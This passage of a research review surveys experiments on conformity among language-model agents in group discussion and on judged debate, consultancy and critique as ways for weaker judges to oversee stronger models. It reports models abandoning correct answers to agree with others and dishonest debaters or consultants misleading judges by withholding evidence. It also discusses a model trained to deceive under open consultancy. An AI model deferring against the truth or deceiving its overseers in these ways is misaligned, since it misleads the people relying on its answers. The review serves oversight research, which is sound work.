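| One of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |

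Across all ten groups, accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 comparisons, sometimes even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones. With two copies of GPT-4o-mini and one of Mistral, the drops were at most 2.2 points, which could be chance. The drops of 7 to 8 points with two copies of Llama and one of Mistral are less likely to be chance. Mistral's presence explains only part of them, since accuracy also fell by 3 to 4 points when three copies of Llama talked to each other.

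All ten groups did worse on common sense after discussion, while six of the ten improved in mathematics. One common-sense question asks what a product that doesn't last has a reputation for doing, and the options include "wearing out", "falling apart" and "disintegrating". An agent can make a decent case for several of these, and nobody can prove which one the test's writers had in mind, whereas in mathematics an agent can check a calculation. As with groups of people, discussion seems to work better when those who are wrong can recognise the right answer once they hear it.

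Wynn and colleagues also found that more individual answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. An agent was most likely to drop a correct answer when neither of the other two shared it. Such counts can make agents look worse than they are, because a group that is right 80% of the time has four times as many right answers to lose as wrong ones to correct. Which change is more common also depends on the models and the questions. In Ferreira and colleagues' tests, corrections outnumbered losses by almost two to one.

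### Changes that the others did not cause

Some agents would have changed their answers without any discussion. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, had five copies of GPT-4o answer questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and analysed 1,040 questions on which the copies disagreed. They then asked every copy again under three separate conditions: reconsidering alone, seeing the others' answers, and seeing the others' answers and reasons. When the copies reconsidered alone, they changed 37% of their answers.

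Conformity means changing an answer because others hold a different one, regardless of how good their reasons are. Hao and colleagues counted a change as conformity only if a copy had kept its answer when it reconsidered alone but adopted another copy's answer after seeing it. Of the copies that had kept their answer when they reconsidered alone, 29% conformed.

| When the answer first changed | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to another wrong answer |
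|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Seeing the others' answers | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Seeing their reasons as well | 146 | 166 | 175 |

In the last row, reading the reasons turned slightly more right answers wrong than wrong answers right, although reasons are supposed to make discussion better than counting votes. That difference could be chance, and the row contains only copies that hadn't changed their answers after seeing the others' answers alone. The copies did have some ability to tell which answers were right. With the amount of support for their first answer held equal, 40% of the copies that could have adopted a right answer did so after reading the reasons, while 32% of those with a right answer gave it up for a wrong one. But for about half of the copies with a settled wrong answer, nobody else in the group had the right one. Over the whole test, a vote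 scored 77.35% whether the copies had read each other's reasons or had reconsidered alone.

False reasons can also persuade models. Hao and colleagues showed models another agent's wrong answer to questions on which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead. GPT-4o adopted the answer 65% of the time when the agent merely asserted it, 78% when the agent added text that did nothing to solve the problem, and 87% when the agent gave a plausible but wrong argument. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a newer model, was harder to mislead, but the wrong argument was still the most persuasive. It adopted the answer 24% of the time after the assertion, 12% after the unhelpful text, and 37% after the wrong argument.

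### Majorities and minorities in logic puzzles

*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) uses puzzles in which every step has a correct answer. Each player is a knight, who always tells the truth; a knave, who always lies; or a spy, who may do either. Suppose there is exactly one spy. Violet says that the number of spies is odd, Uma says that Violet is lying, and Xavier says that exactly one of Violet and himself is a knave.

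Violet is telling the truth, so she isn't a knave, and Uma is lying. Xavier's statement can't be true, because it would make him the knave, and knaves can't tell the truth. So he is lying too, but he can't be the knave, because that would make his statement true. Xavier is therefore the spy, Uma the knave and Violet the knight.

The agents discussed one player at a time, so the researchers could compare each agent's position before and after every exchange. Most teams had three agents, drawn from models such as GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

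Agents that started in a correct majority stayed right more than 97% of the time with every model. Agents that started in an incorrect majority ended up right much less often. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 34.4% of cases and GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in only 3.6% in one of its teams. Agents in a correct minority kept their answer more often than agents in an incorrect minority corrected theirs.

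Wu and colleagues attribute agents' failures in incorrect majorities to group pressure. But an agent in an incorrect majority already has the wrong answer, so it would fail even if it ignored the group and kept that answer. The minority result also suggests that agents tended to keep their first answers. The results on these puzzles are therefore better evidence that weak models can't find a mistake they share than that they give in to group pressure.

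To test whether agents followed good arguments, the researchers had another model, DeepSeek-R1, rate the arguments from 1 to 4. Agents that followed arguments rated 3 or 4 ended up right more than 90% of the time. Most of the models that did not were right less than 55% of the time. This result is partly circular, because DeepSeek-R1 was given the solution and told to reserve high ratings for arguments that correctly spotted an error. The result also doesn't show whether agents follow the arguments they find best, since the researchers didn't ask them to rate any.

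The effect of a good argument also depended on who heard it. On puzzles with eight players, teammates ended up right 80% of the time after GPT-5 mini gave a good argument, and 93% of the time after GPT-4.1 mini, a weaker model, gave one. Wu and colleagues attribute this gap to GPT-5 mini's teammates being weaker and less able to recognize a good argument.

Despite these failures, the share of four-player puzzles that the teams solved completely rose from 17% before the discussion to 69% after it, and the share of eight-player puzzles rose from 3% to 36%. It is unclear how much of this gain came from discussion, because the agents reworked the whole puzzle after discussing each player, and the researchers did not compare them with agents that reworked it alone the same number of times.

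### When giving in is reasonable

If several people disagree with you, that is some evidence that you are wrong. How strong it is depends on how reliable they are and whether they could all have made the same mistake. For a question with two possible answers, suppose an agent's own answer has a chance $p$ of being right, and $k$ others, each right with probability $q$ and independent of one another, give the opposite answer. The odds that the first agent is right are

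$$\frac{p}{1-p}\left(\frac{1-q}{q}\right)^{k}$$

Say an agent answers that Rome is farther north than New York, and three others disagree.

| How the agent chose Rome | The three others | Chance that Rome is right |
|---|---|---|
| A guess that is right 60% of the time | Three independent guesses, each right 60% of the time | 31% |
| A guess that is right 60% of the time | Three copies that all go by snowfall and always agree | 50% |
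| A look at the latitudes, a method right 95% of the time | Three independent guesses, each right 60% of the time | 85% |

In the first row, the agent should switch. In the second row, it has no reason to switch, because three copies that share one error provide no more evidence than one copy. In the third row, it should keep its answer, because it has better evidence than the others combined.

Even agents from different companies often have good reason to give in to a majority. In *Minority Sentinel*, 686 discussions ended with two agents against one. The lone agent was right in 25.5% of those cases, so judging only by the split, its answer was probably wrong. But sensible switching can still harm the group, because the final vote counts an agent that followed the others as if it had reached their answer independently.

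Models also tend to give disagreement more weight than it deserves. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) compared how much models changed their confidence with how much they should have according to probability theory. Opposing advice changed their confidence about 2.6 times as much as it should have, while supporting advice changed it only slightly too much. In another of Hao and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o's final answer was right 14% of the time when one of four other agents had the right answer, 61% when two did and 89% when three did. Relying this heavily on how many agents agree is risky when the agents are copies of the same model, because copies often share their errors.

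### Agreeableness and deference

A model can also give in without finding the others convincing. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked models questions with an unstated step, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família is?" A model has to work out "Spain" before it can answer "Madrid". After a model answered correctly, three scripted agents gave the same wrong answer, and the model answered again. Qwen3.5-4B switched to the wrong answer 8% of the time, Gemma-4-E4B 25%, Qwen3.6-27B 39% and Llama 3.1 8B 90%.

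The researchers then used a method that estimates, from a model's internal activity, which words it is close to producing. In three of the four models, the unstated step was still clearly detectable after the model had switched answers. In the two Qwen models, strengthening the step's signal sometimes brought back the original answer. These results show that agreement at the end of a discussion can overstate how much the models' reasoning has changed. They don't prove that the models secretly disagreed with the others, because a model can work out a step without believing the conclusion.

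The rates also depended on whether the model could see its own earlier answer. When Ni and Zou hid it, Qwen3.5-4B gave in 89% of the time instead of 8%, while Llama gave in 71% of the time instead of 90%. A model's conformity rate therefore means little without the details of the setup.

One suspected cause is post-training. If people prefer answers that agree with them, training on their ratings can make a model agreeable to users, and Wynn and colleagues suggest that it might then become agreeable to other agents too. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) also points to training methods, because conformity in its simulated social situations did not follow capability. The conformity rate was 64% for GPT-4o-mini, 79% for the much stronger DeepSeek V4 Pro and 92% for Llama 3.3 70B. But these models also differ in their pretraining, so the comparison can't separate its effect from that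 of post-training.

Models may also have learned deference from human writing. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people often gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line after everyone else in the room had given it. Some models respond to who is speaking. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026), four of six models conformed more when votes had names attached, though GPT-5.1 and Llama 3.1 8B did not. However, *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) removed the speaker and kept only the asserted answer, and most of the effect remained. Much of what looks like social pressure may therefore be the effect of reading a wrong answer.

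Uncertainty also makes models more likely to abandon an answer. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found conformity in every model it tested, but mostly towards answers close to the model's own. Models hardly ever moved to a distant answer, whereas a purely agreeable model would. Ten other participants were often no more effective than five at changing a model's answer.

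### Human and simulated groups

If models had simply copied how people behave in discussions, groups of models should behave like groups of people. *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu et al., 2026) tested this with 2,832 Americans in groups of four. The members of each group privately rated their agreement with one controversial statement from −2.5 to +2.5, discussed it with each of the others in turn, and rated it again. Models such as GPT-5 mini and Llama 3.1 70B then played the same people, starting from each person's background, first opinion and first post.

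To see how far the members of a group moved towards each other, the researchers subtracted the spread of opinion at the start from the spread at the end:

$$\Delta SD = SD_{\text{final}} - SD_{\text{initial}}$$

A group with ratings of −2.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 2.5 has a standard deviation of 2.5. If the ratings move to −0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, the standard deviation falls to 0.5, a change of −2.

On seven statements where science has an answer, such as the claim that the planets' positions at birth influence personality, the spread of opinion in the human groups hardly changed. The simulated groups converged much more, in both their private ratings and their public posts. Copying people therefore can't fully explain the models' convergence in discussions like these, although people may defer more on questions they care less about. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B converged much less after Chuang and colleagues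 trained the model on the human messages, which shows that post-training can change this tendency.

Converging less isn't necessarily better, though, because a group can hold on to a false belief about astrology. The comparison measured how much opinions converged, not whether they became more accurate.

### Mixing different models

Copies of one model share errors, so an obvious remedy is to combine different models. A mixed group can produce a right answer that copies of one model would miss, but a weaker model can also introduce its own mistakes. In Wynn and colleagues' tests, discussion raised the MMLU score of a group with one copy of each of three models from 57.8% to 63.4%. GPT-4o-mini, one of the three, scored 82.6% alone, so using it without the other two would have been better.

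In the logic puzzles, a strong mixed team of Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini slightly outperformed three copies of GPT-5 nano, though the other two models may have been better at the puzzles. *Social Reasoning in Machines* (Pecher, 2026), a master's dissertation at the University of Bath, reports that discussion among sufficiently different models can improve answers even when some of them do poorly alone. Pecher instructed the agents to look for flaws in each other's answers, expecting this to keep them from agreeing too easily.

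### Instructions to resist

Wynn and colleagues tried to make agents care about the truth by telling them to maximise their points, with one point for each correct answer and none otherwise. The agents still gave up correct answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often.

Hao and colleagues instead gave the agents most likely to follow others an instruction to think independently. These agents made fewer harmful changes, but also fewer helpful ones, and accuracy did not measurably improve. When the researchers used the answer key to pick out agents that were right and at high risk of switching, a similar instruction raised accuracy by almost 15 points. The instruction can therefore protect right answers, but someone has to know beforehand which answers are right. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) describes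 a general trade-off between resisting wrong answers and accepting right ones.

Hiding who gave each answer is a more limited remedy. *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) extends the model in which an agent keeps a count for each answer. It lets the agent give its own previous answer a weight $w_{\text{own}}$ and another agent's answer a weight $w_{\text{peer}}$. When the two answers differ, the chance of adopting the other agent's answer minus the chance of keeping its own is

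$$\frac{(\alpha_{\text{peer}} - \alpha_{\text{own}}) + (w_{\text{peer}} - w_{\text{own}})}{\text{total count after the update}}$$

where $\alpha_{\text{peer}}$ and $\alpha_{\text{own}}$ are the agent's old counts for the two answers. Take an agent with a count of 3 for Rome, its own answer, and 2 for New York. If both weights are 1, the result is −1/7, so it is more likely to keep Rome. If it gives the other agent's answer a weight of 3, the result is +1/9, and it is more likely to switch. An agent that can't tell which answer is its own has no basis for weighting them differently. But this removes only the bias towards or against a source, and a majority of anonymous answers can still be wrong.

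### Rules for trusting a minority

Another approach is to let the agents discuss freely and correct the vote afterwards. If a group splits two to one and one side is right, overruling the majority improves expected accuracy only when the lone agent is more likely than not to be right. Always trusting the minority would have lowered accuracy in the *Minority Sentinel* discussions by 19 points.

*Minority Sentinel* trains a small classifier, not a language model, to estimate this chance from 22 features of the discussion. The most useful features measure how much the agents supported each side's reasoning. Others record whether the minority kept its position and offered new arguments. The classifier overruled 48 majorities, 39 of them correctly, and raised overall accuracy by 1.7 points. When GPT-4o read the same discussions and decided for itself, it overruled 70 majorities correctly and 94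 wrongly. It may have shared some of the debaters' errors.

The classifier's gain is probably slightly overstated, because the researchers chose a separate cut-off for each set of questions using the results on those same questions. With the best single cut-off for all the sets, the gain was 1.1 points. The method worked best in school mathematics, where all 11 of its reversals were right and accuracy rose by 8 points. A lone agent that is right about a sum can point to the mistake in the others' arithmetic, which makes it easier to tell from the transcript that the agent is right. On common-sense questions, where the lone agent was right almost half the time, the classifier made only five reversals, two of them wrong.

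## When does hearing both sides help a judge who knows less?

In judged debate, each debater has to defend an assigned answer, so neither can give in to the other, but the judge can still choose the wrong side. Since 2022, researchers have tested whether hearing both sides makes judges more accurate. Their results varied with the debaters, what the judge could see and what they compared debate with.

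### Debates about stories

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) used QuALITY, a reading test based mostly on science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Professional writers read each story and wrote a short argument for one of two answers, with up to three quotations. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. The judges, 194 online workers, had 90 seconds to look at the story.

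On the largest group of questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% when they also saw the writers' quotations, and 71.7% when they saw the quotations and the arguments. The three conditions ranked the same way on the other questions. So the quotations helped, but the arguments added nothing. One possible reason is that the writers didn't reply to each other, so nobody pointed out a false claim.

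Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added a round of rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. One question was what an alien ship mainly wants. The writer defending the wrong answer argued that the ship was delivering its passengers to bounty hunters, citing as evidence that the ship's masters wanted them unharmed. The opposing writer pointed out in the rebuttal that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

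This time the judges had up to five minutes for each decision and could decline to answer. They were right 74.8% of the time with quotations alone, 72.8% after reading the first arguments and 72.2% after the rebuttals. These differences could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the rebuttals helped.

Michael and colleagues then changed several conditions at once. They hid the story from the judge completely, recruited most of their debaters from a university debate team, and let the judge ask questions and decide when to stop. Each judge received the score

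$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t$$

where $p$ is the probability that the judge finally gave the right answer and $t$ is the number of extra rounds the judge asked for. A judge who stops at once with no idea scores −1. One who asks for two more rounds and ends up 80% sure of the right answer scores about −0.42. This rewards judges for being honest about their uncertainty, and for continuing only if they expect to learn something.

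Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. If the two methods were equally good, a gap this large would be fairly unlikely ($p = 0.04$). But the consultancies began months after the debates and had somewhat different participants, so differences other than the method may have contributed to the gap.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared. Judges were right in 78% of GPT-4's debates and 80% of its consultancies. GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already used and seldom engaged with its opponent's points. Judges also rejected the wrong answer in 87% of the consultancies where GPT-4 defended one, compared with 60% when the consultant was a person. This left fewer successful lies for an opponent to expose.

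Khan and colleagues used stronger models as debaters. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a program submitted the one it rated most persuasive. Julian Michael told Quanta Magazine that an effect appeared because the models had become good enough at debating.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Reading the whole story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | About 92% |
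| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | Not tested |

The best-known result in favour of judged debate comes from the hidden-text setting. In it, debate closed about 60% of the gap between a model judge that knew nothing about the story and one that had read all of it.

### Quotations or arguments?

Quotations from a story the judge can't see could help the judge even if neither debater refuted anything. To test this, Khan and colleagues limited debaters to only arguments or only quotations. GPT-4 Turbo, as the judge, was least accurate with arguments alone and most accurate with quotations alone. Adding arguments to the quotations made it less accurate because they helped the debater defending the wrong answer.

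Extra rounds didn't help either. Debaters can't rebut each other until the second round, yet model judges did best after one or two rounds, and GPT-3.5 did clearly worse with more. Kenton and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit on these stories comes from the program that verifies quotations. They doubted that people supervising a much more capable AI would have such a program.

However, the number of quotations can't fully explain how well judges do. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, human consultants revealed 5.8% of the story on average and human debaters only 3.5%, but judges did better with the debaters. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

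Suppose the judge in the debate about Rome and New York can't open an atlas but can trust quotations from it. A consultant arguing for New York could fill several pages with accurate quotations about snowfall and never mention latitude. An opponent could settle the question with a single quotation about latitude. So hearing both sides may help because two rivals choose the evidence, even if their arguments add nothing to it.

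That would still be a useful kind of debate, similar to the 2018 experiment in which debaters revealed pixels that they couldn't misreport. But it is narrower than what Irving and colleagues wanted, because they hoped debaters would expose bad reasoning as well as missing evidence. Arguments may also still help people, since Khan and colleagues ran the quotations-only test with a model judge. Parrish and colleagues used human judges, but those judges could look at the story themselves.

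Khan and colleagues accept that debate depends on evidence the judge can trust. Without it, a debater could invent a different story. They expect debaters in other fields to use other kinds of evidence, such as experimental data in physics, but note that a model may also know things it can't cite.

### When the judge can see everything

Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate still helps when the judge lacks ability instead of information. They used nine sets of questions. In three, only the debaters could read an article with the relevant information. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

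When the judges couldn't see the article, debate made all of them except the weakest, Gemma 7B, more accurate than they were when answering alone. But every judge did better when it read the article itself than when it judged a debate. On the text questions with nothing hidden, the weaker judges gained little or nothing from debate, and Gemini Pro 1.5 became less accurate when it judged debates between copies of itself. Cutting the debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference.

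The transcripts help explain why. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates in which Gemini Pro 1.5, their strongest judge, had reached the wrong verdict. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of these the judge itself made a logical error. The honest debater had often found the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge didn't use this information. The other 12 were about common misconceptions. In half of these, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose a reading that suited its answer.

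In some of these debates, then, a debater refuted the other side, but the judge couldn't recognise it. A quotation can directly give a judge missing information, but a judge who reasons badly may also misjudge an explanation of the mistake. Kenton and colleagues suggest that developers had trained these models mainly to answer questions, and that training them to judge debates might help. Their study only instructed debaters to argue, so its results provide little evidence about debaters trained to win.

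### Is consultancy a fair comparison?

Debate beat consultancy throughout their study, but Kenton and colleagues consider consultancy a weak baseline because it can force the model to lie. A model that people use would normally give the answer it believes.

Fabien Roger (2024), in *Open Consultancy*, proposed letting the model choose its answer. He argued that this could work even with a model that wants to deceive people, provided that developers train it to be as convincing as possible. Let $c_{\text{true}}$ be the probability that the judge believes the model's best case for the true answer, and $c_{\text{false}}$ the probability that the judge believes its best case for the false one. A model that is rewarded for convincing the judge, and knows both numbers, will argue for the truth exactly when

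$$c_{\text{true}} > c_{\text{false}}$$

Say the correct answer is Rome, and a judge believes the best case for Rome 80% of the time and the best case for New York 60% of the time. In ordinary consultancy, the judge is right 60% of the time. In open consultancy, a trained model will always choose Rome, because that gets it more reward. Roger would then take the model's choice as the answer and ignore the judge's verdict, so accuracy on this question would be 100%. But if the case for New York were more convincing, the trained model would always choose New York.

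A commenter on the post objected that nothing makes the truth more convincing when only one side speaks. A model could write a plausible proof that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a judge who reads only one might accept it. In a debate, the judge sees both proofs and has to choose between them. Another commenter thought open consultancy was a good baseline, but said the fair comparison would be with a debate in which the debaters also choose their answers.

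Kenton and colleagues approximated both using existing conversations. They took the consultancies in which the assigned answer happened to be the one the model would have given, and in each debate they marked the debater with that answer as the protagonist. On questions with hidden articles, judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with debate. On the other questions, the best judge did about equally well with both, and weaker judges did better with open consultancy. The first published graphs understated the accuracy of open consultancy. Kenton and colleagues corrected them in July 2024, after comments from Roger led them to look for bugs.

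Open consultancy did well partly because the model was usually right. It chose the correct answer on 88% of the questions with hidden articles and 84% of the other text questions. Judges noticed the model's wrong answers far more often in a debate than in open consultancy, but they also rejected its correct answers somewhat more often.

The better comparison therefore depends on what the verdict is for. Someone who just wants an answer may do better to trust a model that is right 84% of the time. But a developer who uses the verdicts as rewards needs the judge to catch the 16% of answers that are wrong, because training would otherwise reinforce the model's mistakes.

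### A critic and a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues tested judges as a source of such rewards, using much newer models and hiding no information from the judge. A strong model, the proposer, defended its solutions to 976 programming problems and 120 grid puzzles, and a weaker judge decided whether each solution was correct. They compared debate, in which a copy of the proposer acted as critic, with open consultancy, which had no critic.

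So that a judge couldn't score well by approving everything, Elasky and colleagues used a measure called macro-F1. For the verdict "correct", let $h$ be the number of correct solutions that the judge approves, $f$ the number of wrong solutions it approves, and $m$ the number of correct solutions it rejects. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2h}{2h + f + m}$$

The same formula, with right and wrong solutions swapped, gives a score for the verdict "incorrect". Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. The table shows two invented judges who each assess 100 solutions, 70 of them correct.

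| Judge (invented numbers) | Accuracy | $F_1$ for "correct" | $F_1$ for "incorrect" | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 70% | 0.82 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Approves 63 correct and 15 wrong solutions | 78% | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

The second judge is 8 points ahead in accuracy but 30 points ahead in macro-F1, so a 14-point gain in macro-F1 doesn't mean 14 more correct verdicts in every 100.

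| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Problems each can solve alone | Gain over consultancy (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% and 28.8% | 15.7 points |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% and 12.5% | 14.0 points |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% and 65.2% | 7.3 or 14.0 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% and 59.0% | 1.4 points (could be chance) |
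| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 points (could be chance) |

Debate helped in three of the five pairs and had no clear effect in the other two. The larger Qwen pair has two figures because the gain depended on the judge's instructions. Simpler instructions improved the judge's performance under consultancy, which halved the gain from debate. Elasky and colleagues regard 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate.

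In the three successful pairs, the score for "incorrect" rose by 21 to 25 points, while the score for "correct" rose by only 4 to 7. Hearing only the proposer's defense made judges more likely to accept its solution, whether it was right or wrong. A critic gave them something specific to check, such as an input on which the program would fail.

Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that separated the successful pairs from the others. The first is that the critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the problem and the solution. The critic was better in the three successful pairs, and the judge's score after reading the criticism came within 3 points of the critic's. In the other two pairs, the critic was about as good as the judge, so the judge had little to gain from the criticism.

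Hearing both sides helped when the strong model was better than the judge at checking solutions. In all five pairs, the strong model was better at checking solutions than at finding them, but that wasn't enough to make debate help.

The second condition is that the judge must check the criticism. If a critic says that a program fails on an empty list, for example, the judge must work through the program with an empty list rather than just note that the two models disagree and pick the one that sounds more credible. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts to see how often judges who reached the right verdict had worked anything out for themselves. In the successful pairs, they did so in at least 88% of cases under both consultancy and full debate. For gpt-oss-20B, the share fell from 82% under consultancy to 31% in debates, and for Qwen3-4B from 67% to 53%. Having a critic seems to have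 made these two judges check less for themselves.

This second condition may also explain some of the older failures, since the judge in Kenton and colleagues' logic puzzles was often shown a correct objection and still gave the wrong answer. Elasky and colleagues don't claim to reconcile the two studies, which used different tasks and rules.

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later speeches, judges in the successful pairs reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. A single critique takes less computation than a full debate, so they suggest using one when the aim is only to label a solution. Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues had also found that extra rounds didn't help model judges. In theory, debate works by using many rounds to narrow a dispute to something the judge can check, but none of these three experiments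 showed that happening. Longer exchanges might still be useful in training, but Elasky and colleagues did not test this.

The extra computation doesn't seem to explain the gain, at least in programming, because adding a second consultant instead of a critic did not produce the same improvement. The choice of baseline probably doesn't explain it either. In the successful pairs, the critic was clearly better than the judge had been with the solution alone, and the judge ended up about as good as the critic.

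But with only five pairs, a meaningless measure that ranked them at random would still put the three successful ones at the top one time in ten, and Elasky and colleagues considered other measures before settling on this one. In every pair, either both conditions held or neither did, so the experiment can't show whether one would be enough. The successful pairs were also the most capable, and they included both puzzle pairs, so ability or the type of task could partly explain the results.

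If the judge ends up about as accurate as the critic, a developer could use the critic's opinion directly. The reason to keep a judge is that the critic might be dishonest. The models in this experiment were free to say what they believed, so the experiment shows that judges can make use of an honest critic, but not whether they can resist a dishonest one.

### Cooperation instead of opposition

If weak judges have trouble following a dispute, the models could try to settle it before the judge decides. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, using 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two models had given different answers and exactly one was right. In disagreement resolution, each model looked for the crux, the step or assumption they disagreed about, and then either kept its answer or adopted the other model's.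 This continued until they agreed or reached five turns. In the debates, each model had to keep defending its first answer.

The judges were two weak models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. The table gives their average accuracy, except in the last row, which gives the accuracy of the better model on its own.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% |
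| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% |
| Separate arguments from both models | 59.3% | 54.6% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% |
| Always taking the better model's answer | 64.4% | 64.9% |

Averaged over both pairs, disagreement resolution reached 62.1% and debate 49.2%. Comparing debate with the judge alone, which scored much lower, is misleading because the judge alone had to choose among all the options, while after a debate it chose between two answers, one of which was always right. Guessing between those two would have given 50%, so these judges apparently got nothing from the debates beyond a shorter list of options.

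Disagreement resolution helped mainly by leaving the judge with little to decide. The models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. The method is therefore closer to group discussion than to judged debate, and it shares some of group discussion's weaknesses. GPT-4o changed its answer in 86% of its recorded decisions, often from right to wrong. With GPT-4o and Claude, reading the two models' separate arguments worked better than letting them settle their disagreement.

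Jiang and colleagues also compared judges of different strength, though only with GPT-4o and Claude. For the weakest judges, disagreement resolution was 6.3 points more accurate than debate. For the two stronger groups, it was 3.7 and 2.8 points less accurate. These last two differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they fit the idea that a judge needs a certain level of ability to benefit from debate.

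The method also assumes that both models are honestly looking for the right answer. Jiang and colleagues warn of "agreement traps", in which the models agree on a wrong answer. With GPT-4o and Claude, this happened in roughly four out of ten cases, and the judge almost always accepted their answer. In a debate, the model that started with the right answer would have kept defending it.

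## Do people and models judge debates equally well?

The judges in Elasky et al. and Jiang et al. were all models. Models are cheaper and faster than people, and training a system through debate takes more verdicts than people could easily give. But Irving et al. proposed debate as a way for people to check AI systems. Results with model judges apply to people only if both respond to debates in similar ways.

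Carro and colleagues compared the verdicts of 507 people with more than 75,000 verdicts from models, and concluded that debate helps people correct their judgments but does not reliably help weaker models.

The researchers chose ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, and wrote ten pairs of statements on each. For supersonic aircraft, the true general belief is that people have built them, and the false one is that nobody has managed to. One pair of statements concerns American policy in the 1970s. The true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The false one is that the country paid for exploratory research and lost interest when the idea proved unworkable.

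Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair of statements for three rounds, and each had to argue from the general belief that fitted its statement. Before reading a debate, each person chose one of the two general beliefs, then one of the two specific statements, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After reading it, they chose between the statements again. Each person saw only one debate, so nobody could learn from earlier ones.

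### What people gained from the debates

People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but did not improve under consultancy. Most of the gain came from people who began with the false general belief.

| Method | General belief at the start | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | True | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate | False | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Consultancy | True | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
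| Consultancy | False | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |

People who began with a false belief were still wrong more often than right after the debate. They also had the most room to improve. If the debate had only made everyone guess at random, their accuracy would have risen from 20% to 50%, and the whole debate group's accuracy from 41.3% to 50%. The group's final accuracy was 57.6% (53 of 92 people), which is not clearly better than guessing.

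The changes in people's answers are better evidence that the debates favored the truth. Of the 23 people who switched statements, 19 switched to the right one. Only 4 of the 38 people who had started out right switched, whereas about half of them would have if they had been guessing.

It is less certain that debate was better than consultancy. A significant gain under one method and none under the other doesn't prove that the methods differ. Carro and colleagues report no direct test of this for people, but their counts allow a rough one. After the debate or consultancy, 53 of 92 people were right in the debate group and 39 of 80 in the consultancy group. If the methods were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in four. The groups' changes in accuracy differ by 19 percentage points, which is harder to attribute to chance ($p \approx 0.03$), but the debate group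 started 10 points lower and had more mistakes to correct.

Debate did better than consultancy mainly because fewer people abandoned right answers, although the paper's title emphasizes correcting wrong ones. Under consultancy, 18 of the 41 people who started out right switched to the false statement, compared with 4 of 38 under debate. Wrong answers became right about equally often, in 16 of 39 cases under consultancy and 19 of 54 under debate.

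Carro and colleagues also tested whether people learned something about the topic beyond the statement under debate. After the debate, they asked another 89 people about a different statement on the same topic. For example, someone who had learned that supersonic airliners existed might work out that an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight rather than a test flight. The 89 people were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as people asked about the debated statement itself. But the margin of error runs from 49% to 67%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing, so they may not have learned anything that helped them judge the new statement.

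### Claims on which people already have opinions

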